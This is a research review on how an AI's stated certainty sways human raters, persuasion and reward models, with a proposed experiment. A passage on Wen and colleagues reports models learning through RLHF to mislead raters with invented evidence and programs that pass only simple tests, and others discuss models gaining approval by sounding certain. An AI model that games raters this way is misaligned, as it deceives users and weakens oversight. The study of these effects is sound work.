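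When the researchers told a model to express doubt, its reasons changed along with its stated certainty. In a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the doubtful explanation suggested that the carts might move in different directions, which made it a worse argument for the right answer as well as a less confident one. The versions with no explanation avoid this problem because "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" contains no reasons. Certainty could still have served as a cue or an argument in those versions, or influenced how people thought about the question.

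Long explanations made people more confident in the answers than short ones did, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This resembles the way a long list of reasons persuades people who are not examining each one. But people may instead have examined the long explanations and failed to find the mistakes.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But matching did not make people more accurate when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much without a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they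 were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer was right on 39% of those questions.

In an earlier experiment, Kim and colleagues (2024) varied how an AI worded its doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that they found "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance on wrong answers, and that an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. The hedge could have made people read more critically. But if a model hedges more often when it is wrong, people who simply obey its hedges will also rely less on its wrong answers.

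### Effects on checking

If an AI's stated certainty changes how much people check its answers, it is playing something close to the amount-of-thinking role. Villavicencio and colleagues recorded whether participants clicked on an AI's links or searched the web. Their 192 participants, who all had degrees but did not work in medicine, answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four of them. One group saw no information about uncertainty, another saw a single number for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a number for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the answer with doubtful words highlighted in red.

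Highlighting individual words made people agree with the AI slightly more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% for right answers and from 52% to 57% for wrong ones, with no reliable difference between the two increases. The highlighting seems to have made the AI more persuasive without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps marking a few words in red makes the rest of the answer look certain.

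The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group with no uncertainty information. They also clicked on fewer links and were less confident in their own final answers. One participant said they didn't check because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

The diagram may have moved scrutiny from outside sources to the answer itself. It laid out arguments for and against the AI's claim, so people had more to examine without leaving the page. Searches and clicks measure only the use of outside sources, so they can't show whether the diagram reduced scrutiny overall.

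The experiment also manipulated how the AI displayed uncertainty, not how much it expressed. High and low uncertainty usually appeared on different questions, so the results are weak evidence about whether people scrutinize a more certain answer more or less.

None of the displays reliably changed people's accuracy, which was 62% to 66% in every group. People did better than the AI, which was right half the time. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people did no better than their AI. The ability to look things up may explain the difference, although the questions and participants also differed.

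Outside the laboratory, people seem to check AI answers often but not consistently. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 39 said they never checked and 14 said they always did. Looking for more information online was among the most common methods, while asking the AI how confident it was ranked near the bottom.

A source may persuade people even if they do not check it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations increased trust although they only weakly supported the answer. The citations seem to have played the cue role, since their presence mattered more than their content.

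### Conviction in conversation

Experiments on conversations are more realistic than those on single answers, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of certainty. The best-known evidence comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). In the first experiment, people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

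| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 89% | 85% |
| The wrong answer | 46% | 35% |
| Either answer | 68% | 60% |

To explain Claude's advantage, Liu and colleagues counted types of words in the chats. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally" that express the extreme of a scale. Persuaders who used more maximizers were more successful, and this accounted statistically for about 1.5 points of Claude's overall 7.6-point advantage. Claude also hedged less than people did, but hedging did not predict success.

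Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude may have been more persuasive because it was willing to make very confident claims. But the experiment did not manipulate certainty, so this is only a correlation. A persuader might write "You're completely right" because the quiz taker has just agreed, in which case successful persuasion would have led to the maximizer ("completely"). Claude's messages were also about five times as long as people's, and its maximizers may have accompanied better explanations that the word counts missed.

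A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3, which used maximizers even more often than Claude. Overall, it was not significantly more persuasive than people, though it was when it argued for wrong answers. Maximizers again predicted success. If they do cause people to agree, other features of a message can evidently cancel out the benefit.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style of an AI's explanations but did not vary its stated certainty separately. Their 320 participants used the AI's predictions to judge whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations made participants rely more on the AI's predictions, both right and wrong, and did not meaningfully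 change participants' accuracy.

We would expect this if people used the explanations as cues, but also if they weighed them and couldn't tell which were sound. The extremely persuasive versions used exaggerated and manipulative language, so any effect of certainty would be mixed with the effects of other forms of pressure.

A confident style may influence people more than a label naming the source. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, gave 285 people financial advice in the style of an AI, a professional planner or an online community. They varied the style and the stated source independently but kept the recommendation the same. Style affected people's judgments of the advice more broadly, while an expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. People still preferred the planner's style when it had no label. This fits the old exam experiment,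 in which students inferred an author's expertise more from the arguments than from the name. But style included tone and the way the advice explained its reasoning, as well as certainty, and the researchers did not compare good advice with bad.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations). The results varied a lot between studies, but the review did not record how certain the messages sounded or how good their arguments were, so it cannot show whether either affected persuasion.

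### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to discount a confident AI that keeps making mistakes. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often it changed the student's answer in the fifth conversation.

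| Assistant's record | Students learned the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference. The final question was the one the student felt least sure about, which made persuasion easy. But the pattern was the same in a third experiment, when the assistant argued against the correct answer the student was most confident in. With feedback, the assistant that had always been right changed 67% of students' answers and the one that had always been wrong changed 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, not a significant difference.

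The experiments did not manipulate certainty. Jones and colleagues suggest that an assistant's rhetoric, invented explanations or expressions of confidence might make an implausible claim seem more plausible, but they did not test this.

The first experiment tested a prediction based on the elaboration likelihood model. If an assistant has been wrong before, people might think harder about its claims, which should make true claims more persuasive relative to false ones. The results did not support this prediction, and on one measure the difference between the always-right and always-wrong assistants was significant in the opposite direction.

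That is evidence against the amount-of-thinking role for an assistant's record, but it isn't strong, because students may have been unable to spot errors in the answers they knew least about, however hard they thought. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true claims had an advantage over false ones of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. A fair test would use questions where careful thought could reveal the mistake.

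The results for need for cognition suggest more directly that thinking matters. In the first three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded, while rating oneself an expert in the subject did not reduce persuasion. However, Jones and colleagues did not manipulate effort, and the effect is small compared with that of feedback.

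In the third experiment, some students received only a message saying "The correct answer is" followed by the assistant's choice. This message changed 17% of answers in the final round, compared with 42% for a full conversation. An assertion without reasons can thus persuade some people that a confidently held, correct answer is wrong, but a conversation persuades many more, whether because of its arguments or something else about it.

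The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues seems to conflict with the finding that people do not learn without feedback. Quiz takers who had remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less likely to follow Claude afterwards (61% compared with 73%). This could be because stubborn people are more likely to have had this experience, but there was no such drop with human persuaders. People may be able to learn from an AI's mistakes if they are sure enough that the AI is wrong.

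Jones and colleagues also found that people may distrust an AI and follow it anyway. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but it still changed 61% of their answers. Measuring only trust would have made the students seem much less influenced by the assistant than they were.

### Reward models and raters' preferences

How people react to certainty also affects how models learn to write. Developers often ask raters to compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score meant to predict how much raters would like it. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In the usual version:

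*probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, so training on their ratings teaches models to sound sure whether or not they are right. This mechanism is plausible because, if a reward model adds a point for a confident tone, the language model can earn that point on every question, including those it cannot answer. How much raters reward certainty remains to be shown.

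There is good evidence that many reward models favor stated certainty, even in wrong answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared how reward models scored right and wrong answers with and without hedges. Ideally, a plain right answer should score highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. But every model tested scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge. A correction method reduced the bias in all of them.

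This test manipulated certainty and compared right answers with wrong ones, but it does not establish that raters are biased. Suppose that plain answers in the training data are right 80% of the time and hedged ones 60% of the time. Suppose also that raters ignore tone, choose the right answer when only one is right, and otherwise choose at random. They will prefer the plain answer in 60% of comparisons with hedged ones. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to favor plain answers even though the raters ignored tone.

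In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined collections of raters' preferences and concluded that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. This finding was a correlation in existing data, so it is open to the same objection. The same year, Leng and colleagues reported that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality.

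Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo came closer to testing scrutiny in 2024. They prompted models to write more or less assertively and asked paid raters to mark the errors. Raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers, judged against the researchers' own more careful annotations. The raters may have read assertive answers less closely (the amount-of-thinking role), given them the benefit of the doubt (the bias role), or formed a good overall impression and marked few errors to match (the cue role). The design could not separate these explanations.

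More recent evidence shows the opposite pattern in some preference data. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a widely used set of answers to questions about images, which the model GPT-4V had rated. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. "Appears to be" was especially common in the preferred answers, perhaps because it is often the right way to describe an image. However, the paper also found that AI judges can favour longer, more hedged answers when the visual content is the same.

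The rater was an AI, so the result is not evidence about how people think. But it does mean that training on preferences does not have to make models sound more certain. The direction of the effect depends on who or what supplies the ratings, and probably on the task.

Even if human raters clearly prefer answers stated with certainty, the certainty may not have persuaded them. A rater may believe two answers equally and choose the one without hedges because it is easier to read. Another may reasonably think that a hedge makes an answer less useful. To learn whether certainty changes what raters believe, researchers also need to ask them how likely each answer is to be correct.

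### Certainty, answer quality and effort

None of the studies reported here varied all three of stated certainty, answer quality and how hard people think in the same experiment. The table shows what the main studies did and which roles of certainty they could distinguish.

| Study | Stated certainty | Right and wrong answers | Effort | Roles of certainty it could distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
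| Warren and colleagues | Manipulated | Both | Not varied | Amount of thinking from a cue or argument, if readers can spot errors |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Manipulated, along with the reasons | Both | Not varied | The same, but less cleanly |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Manipulated in format only | Both | Checking measured | None clearly |
| Liu and colleagues | Correlated with success | Both | Not varied | None |
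| Marusich and colleagues | Mixed with persuasive style | Both | Not varied | None |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Mixed with advice style | Not compared | Not varied | None |
| Jones and colleagues | Not manipulated | Both | Need for cognition measured | None |
| Hosking and colleagues | Manipulated, along with other wording | Errors counted | Not varied | None clearly |

The validation role is missing from the table because none of these experiments compared certainty stated before an answer with certainty stated after it. Steyvers and colleagues put the statement of certainty at the start of the explanation, while Warren and colleagues put their labels below the answer. Readers could see the whole answer at once, so placing the certainty after it would not ensure that they had formed their thoughts before noticing the certainty.

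Researchers already have ways to vary effort. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites work on cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes people think before they accept an AI's advice. This may reduce overreliance but requires more effort. An experiment could present right or wrong answers, stated with high or low certainty, with or without cognitive forcing, making eight groups. With as many participants as Warren and colleagues had, each group would contain about 640 people. Researchers could then estimate, to within about 0.2 standard deviations, how much the added effort changes certainty's effect on the gap between right and wrong answers.

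## Predicting how stated certainty changes raters' judgements

Suppose an AI answers a factual question and says that it is certain or unsure, and a rater must then approve the answer as correct or reject it. The elaboration likelihood model implies a pattern of approvals for each role the AI's statement of certainty could play, but experiments on AI sources have not yet separated these roles. The predictions below are therefore inferences from the model rather than findings, and most of the evidence behind them concerns attitudes to products and policies.

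The middle columns compare an answer stated with certainty with the same answer stated tentatively.

| Role of certainty | Raters and tasks that favour it | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Remedy most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Hurried, distracted or unmotivated raters | More approval | More approval | More time, better pay for accuracy, training |
| Argument | Careful raters who believe certainty tracks accuracy | More approval | More approval | Better calibration; telling raters the AI's record |
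| Bias | Careful raters with answers that are hard to check | More approval | More approval | Hiding certainty until raters have judged; better evidence |
| Amount of thinking, reduced | Raters of middling effort who think a certain answer needs no checking | Slightly less approval | More approval | The same compulsory checks for every answer |
| Amount of thinking, increased | Raters of middling effort who think a certain answer is worth studying | More approval | Less approval | Equal attention to tentative answers |
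| Validation | Careful raters who see the certainty after the answer | Firmer approval, if raters saw the merits | Firmer rejection, if raters saw the error; otherwise firmer approval | Recording the judgement before showing certainty |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists obstacles to noticing an AI's faults, including too little time, poor interfaces, and gaps in attention, motivation and training. These obstacles should also make raters rely on cues. A longer deadline should help a rater who could have found the error with more time, but not one who can't follow the answer.

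Stated certainty can bias a rater's thinking only when the rater reads carefully and careful reading can't settle whether the answer is right. A rater who runs a program and sees it crash has no reason to rely on the confident sentence above it. But if the answer is a disputed diagnosis, a confident sentence could influence which symptoms the rater focuses on.

The model does not predict whether certainty will increase or reduce checking by raters who put in moderate effort, and the evidence on human speakers is mixed. A reduction seems more likely when the task is to find mistakes, because an answer stated with certainty appears to settle the question the rater was about to investigate. Describing the AI as an expert should matter little here, since the large replication on novices who express certainty and experts who express doubt found almost no interaction between expertise and certainty.

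### When certainty is evidence

An AI's certainty deserves some weight if it accompanies correct answers more often than wrong ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much:

*likelihood ratio = share of correct answers stated with certainty / share of wrong answers stated with certainty*

Suppose a rater gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct, and the AI says "certain" with 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the word "certain" doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3, which raises the probability to 75%. Of 100 such answers, 48 of the 60 correct ones and 16 of the 40 wrong ones come with "certain", so 48 of the 64 answers with the word, or 75%, are correct. Of the 36 without it, 12 are correct, or 33%.

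A rater who ignores this AI's certainty loses useful information. But nobody can determine the likelihood ratio from a single answer, and it may be close to 1. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on one narrow task, judging the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence varied widely between models, so a high figure mostly indicated which model had produced it. Other tasks may give better results, but a rater comparing two models shouldn't assume that "90%" from one is stronger evidence of a correct answer than "70%" from the other.

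A further problem arises if developers train the model on the ratings, because this weakens the evidence that raters rely on. Raters who sensibly give weight to certainty will approve certain answers more often, which rewards the model for expressing certainty more often. Suppose that after training, "certain" appears in 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio has then fallen to 1.06, and an answer stated as certain has a 61% chance of being correct. A rater who learned the old ratio will still put that chance at 75%.

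### Separating leniency from poor discrimination

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse judgements made on imperfect evidence, distinguishes between how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart and how readily they say yes. The percentage of correct decisions mixes the two, as Wixted (2026) explains in *Signal Detection Theory*. In Wixted's example, one person recognises 84% of the faces they have seen before and mistakenly claims to recognise 16% of new ones. Another has rates of 98% and 50%. The first scores 84% correct overall and the second 74%, although their memories are equally good and they differ only in how readily they say they recognise a face.

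Let H be the share of correct answers that raters approve and F the share of wrong answers that they approve. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. The two measures, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models' decisions about when to act, are:

*sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

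*criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]*

A higher d′ means raters better distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means they approve answers more readily. The figures are invented. The baseline row is for answers stated tentatively, and the other rows are for the same answers stated with certainty.

| Case | Correct answers approved (H) | Wrong answers approved (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
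| Baseline | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Certainty as a pure cue | 90% | 57% | 1.1 | −0.73 |
| Certainty reduces scrutiny | 75% | 60% | 0.4 | −0.46 |
| Certainty increases scrutiny | 85% | 30% | 1.6 | −0.26 |

When certainty acts only as a cue, it makes raters more lenient but doesn't affect how well they distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Reduced scrutiny makes them worse at distinguishing the two, because they miss errors in wrong answers and some of the merits of correct ones. The raters in the reduced-scrutiny row have also become somewhat more lenient. If their leniency had stayed the same, they would have approved about 69% of correct answers and 53% of wrong ones.

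A lower criterion is sometimes correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The right criterion also depends on the proportion of answers that are correct. If certainty has a likelihood ratio of 2, a rater who wants to be right as often as possible should lower c by ln(2)/d′, or 0.63. The cue in the table lowers it by only 0.44. When 75% of the certain answers are correct, raters who respond to this cue make the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 75% if they ignore it. When certainty is uninformative and 60% of answers are correct, the cue reduces their accuracy by about one percentage point, from 72% to 71%. Measuring only overall accuracy would therefore largely miss the rise in approval of wrong answers from 40% to 57%.

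c also cannot distinguish a cue from a bias. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated people judging whether a line was long or short. Arrow-like tails on the line made it look 13% longer or shorter than it was, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The simulated people's rule for calling a line "long" stayed the same, so the illusion affected only what they saw, yet it changed c and not d′. Similarly, a tone of certainty might make an answer's reasons seem better or make a rater content with poor reasons, and the approval rates would be identical. Researchers need the raters' thoughts to tell which has happened.

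Validation is even easier to miss. Suppose a rater approves any answer that scores 6 or more on the nine-point formula for thought confidence. With a thought favourability of 0.4, the answer scores 5.8 if the rater half trusts their thoughts about it and 6.6 if they trust them fully, so validation turns a rejection into an approval. With a favourability of −0.4, the same increase in trust lowers the score from 4.2 to 3.4, and the rater rejects the answer either way. In a yes-or-no task, this rater would look more lenient, and d′ would not change. A rater who approves everything above the midpoint of 5 would show no effect. Researchers can detect the widening gap between good and bad answers only if they also ask for ratings on a scale.

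### What a model would learn from the ratings

A model trained on these approvals receives each rating without the rater's reason for it. An approval based on a glance at the word "certain" therefore counts as much as one based on ten minutes of checking. Carefully formed opinions last longer, but that gives them no extra weight, because the training process uses each rating as soon as the rater records it.

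If certainty is a cue, sounding certain raises approval of the language model's answers by 10 percentage points when they are correct and by 17 when they are wrong.

If certainty reduces scrutiny, sounding certain loses 5 points when the answer is correct and gains 20 when it is wrong. A model with some estimate of its own accuracy would then do best to sound certain when its chance of being correct is below 80% and tentative when it is above, the reverse of what a user would want. If certainty increases scrutiny, sounding certain gains 5 points when the answer is correct and loses 10 when it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct exceeds 67%. Raters who respond to certainty by checking harder would therefore give the model a reason to sound certain only when it is likely to be correct.

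Stated certainty also reduces the incentive to be correct. When answers are tentative, a correct one receives 40 points more approval than a wrong one. When they are stated with certainty, the difference is 33 points if certainty is a cue and 15 if it reduces scrutiny.

Wixted recommends having raters choose between two answers rather than approve each one separately, because they can pick the stronger answer without needing a criterion. But this works only if both answers sound equally sure. With the baseline figures, raters would pick a correct answer over a wrong one 78% of the time. If certainty is a cue and only the wrong answer has it, they would pick the correct one 68% of the time. Between two equally good answers, they would choose the certain one 62% of the time. In the reward-model formula, certainty is then worth about half a point, compared with 1.3 points for being correct,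 and certainty is far easier to produce.

When both answers state the same certainty, raters can't use it as a cue to choose between them, but they may still check the answers less carefully. Raters who do so because both answers sound sure would pick the correct one only 62% of the time. Removing the statements of certainty from both answers would be safer.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whatever the answers' quality. This happened even when the answers were identical except for an attached confidence score, so stated confidence seems to act as a cue.

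Models can also learn to exploit weaknesses in raters' judgement that have little to do with certainty. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses raters' judgements or an imitation of them. On questions about long passages, raters approved 41.0% of wrong answers before one version of the training and 65.1% after it. On programming problems, they approved 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. The models barely improved at the tasks, but they had learned to invent more convincing evidence, argue more consistently for wrong answers and write programs that passed the simple tests raters tended to try.

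Wen and colleagues did not vary stated certainty, so their results can't confirm any row of the table. The results do show that training a model on raters' judgements can turn a fault in those judgements into a regular pattern in the model's answers. When the team trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

### Why careful raters are only a partial remedy

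If stated certainty acts as a cue, asking raters to be more careful should remove most of its effect. Raters who work through the answer have better evidence to judge it by than the AI's tone, so they should rate certain and tentative versions of the same answer more similarly. They should also get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, if they can find the errors.

Bias is different because it works through careful thinking. Suppose a rater lists ten thoughts about a medical answer that is hard to check. When the answer sounds tentative, five are favourable and five unfavourable. When it sounds certain, seven are favourable and three unfavourable. If a supervisor asks for twice the effort and the rater lists twenty thoughts in the same proportions, fourteen will be favourable and six unfavourable. The extra effort doesn't reduce the bias, and it probably makes the rater more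 confident in the judgement.

Effort alone may do little to prevent mistakes, as the study by Wen and colleagues illustrates. Raters used the full three minutes for questions about passages both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. Because of the three-minute limit, we can't tell whether raters would have liked to spend longer on the passages, but the programming results make laziness an unlikely explanation.

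Two remedies should work better against bias. One is to show the answer without its stated certainty, collect the judgement, and reveal the certainty afterwards if anyone needs it. As long as raters can't go back and revise, this also prevents the certainty from acting as a cue, changing how closely they scrutinise the answer, or affecting their confidence in their own thoughts (validation). It fails when the certainty is part of the claim, since deleting "may have" changes what the answer says. The other remedy is to make the answer easier to check by giving raters sources, tools or more expertise.

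Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared ways of helping raters check sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant investigated each sentence, and different raters saw different parts of its work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence in its verdict was 62% or less. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and this low confidence were less accurate than unassisted raters. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the assistant was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

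The stated confidence in this study was the assistant's, not that of the answer under review. The verdict without confidence had no significant harmful effect, but that does not establish that adding confidence made the verdict harmful. Still, the results support giving raters material to think about rather than another opinion.

They also suggest that remedies can stop working as raters gain experience. Later, when the pool of raters had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The quoted evidence no longer helped, and the assistant's full output, which included its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made raters less accurate than no help. A developer who tested an interface on new raters could therefore be wrong about how it affects experienced ones.

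Telling raters to ignore a confident tone is easy, but they may overcorrect. If they discount confident answers too much, they might approve 70% of the correct ones and 28% of the wrong ones. Their d′ would still be 1.1, but the language model would learn to hedge everything. It is safer to give raters a specific action to take for every answer, such as "Find a source for the main claim before you decide". Raters should also judge correctness separately from style.

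If stated certainty is useful to users, developers can reward its accuracy separately. A Brier score penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong). The average penalty is lowest when the stated probability matches the actual chance of being correct. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 95% gives 0.36. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested rewards of this type on three small language models. These rewards generally left the models well calibrated, while schemes that penalised overconfidence less tended to leave them overconfident.

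The outcome in this score has to be actual correctness. If developers use raters' approval instead, the model learns to predict approval. With the baseline figures, raters would approve 48% of the model's answers to a kind of question that it answers correctly only 20% of the time. The model would therefore learn to state 48% confidence on those questions, which is 28 percentage points too high.

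### An experiment to separate the roles

The experiment would vary stated certainty (high or low), the answer (correct or wrong), the rater's effort (low, moderate or high) and whether the certainty comes before or after the answer. Effort and placement would differ between raters, which makes six groups. Each rater would see all four combinations of certainty and correctness.

Each group would have 100 raters, and each rater would judge 40 answers, ten of each kind. A separate line would state the certainty, such as "The system is 95% sure" or "The system is 55% sure", so that the wording of the answer stayed the same. Researchers would assign the line at random, so that each answer appeared in both versions. They would choose answers on varied topics and ask experts beforehand how long the errors take to find, since the bias role should appear mostly with errors that take longer.

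Raters in the low-effort groups might have 30 seconds per answer and a number to remember. Those in the moderate-effort groups might have two minutes and no bonus. Those in the high-effort groups might have ten minutes, access to sources and a payment for each right decision. To test whether these conditions worked, raters would also judge ten extra answers with no stated certainty. If d′ on those answers did not rise from one level to the next, the effort manipulation would have failed, regardless of the results for certainty.

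Raters would list their thoughts about only a few randomly chosen answers, because writing forty lists would be exhausting and would make the hurried raters think harder than intended. When the stated certainty comes last, raters would list their thoughts before seeing it, and the answer would then disappear. All raters would next say how much they trusted those thoughts, approve or reject the answer, and estimate the chance that it was correct. The software would record the time spent checking, the sources opened and the tests run.

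Each role then predicts a different combination of results:

- If certainty is a cue, it lowers c most in the low-effort groups, in either position, without changing the thoughts or the checking.
- If it biases thinking, it makes thoughts more favourable in the high-effort groups, mainly when it comes first and the errors are hard to find.
- If it changes the amount of thinking, it changes both checking time and d′ in the moderate groups, and only when it comes first.
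- If it validates thoughts, it increases trust in them in the high-effort groups when it comes last, and pushes the estimates for well-liked and badly liked answers further apart.
- If it is an argument, careful raters mention it among their reasons when it comes first, and give it weight in either position.

Another high-effort group could help to show whether stated certainty acts as an argument or as a bias. Its members would learn at the start that the researchers had assigned the certainty at random. Careful raters would then have no reason to treat the certainty as evidence, so any remaining effect on their thoughts would be bias. Raters who suspected a bias might overcorrect and approve less of confidently stated answers.

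Each rater judges only ten answers of each kind, so someone who approves 80% of correct answers in the long run will approve all ten about one time in nine. Their d′ then can't be calculated, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes, adds 0.5 to the number approved and 1 to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. With 100 raters, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.17 on the change in d′ within a group, and about 0.24 on the difference between two groups' changes. These margins account only for the small number of answers, and differences between raters and between topics would widen them, but a fall in d′ from 1.1 to 0.4 should still be easy to see.

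### From attitudes to judgements of correctness

The elaboration likelihood model explains how people evaluate things by their own standards, whereas an answer to a factual question is correct or wrong whatever the rater thinks. More thinking therefore may not have the same effect on factual judgements. When Jones and colleagues tried out their two-option reasoning questions on 90 students, the average score was 47%, slightly worse than guessing, and average confidence was 64%. On questions that mislead people's intuition, a rater who thinks harder may just find better reasons for the wrong answer, so greater scrutiny could reduce d′.

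Thought favourability may also predict judgements of correctness poorly. Someone deciding whether to support a new exam can weigh six advantages against two drawbacks. But a rater who has six favourable thoughts about a proof should still reject it if they also notice that the third line divides by zero. When finding one error can settle the question, stated certainty has less opportunity to bias a careful rater than it does when they judge a policy. Researchers would need to record how serious each objection was, not just the number of objections.

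People may treat an AI differently from a human speaker. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. If raters already assume that an AI is probably right, a statement of certainty might add little, and a statement of doubt might have a larger effect. That assumption could change with experience, even during a single shift, since Liu and colleagues found that their AI persuaders became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while human persuaders did not.

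A rater's task can also change which thoughts stated certainty validates. Raters who compare AI systems are often judging the source, and Clark and colleagues found that people doing so trusted their criticism of weak arguments more when the source had low credibility. If a bad answer ends with a statement of certainty, these raters might therefore trust their objections less, while raters asked only whether the answer is correct are predicted to trust theirs more. The proposed experiment could test this by asking half the raters to judge the AI system and the other half to judge whether the answer is correct.
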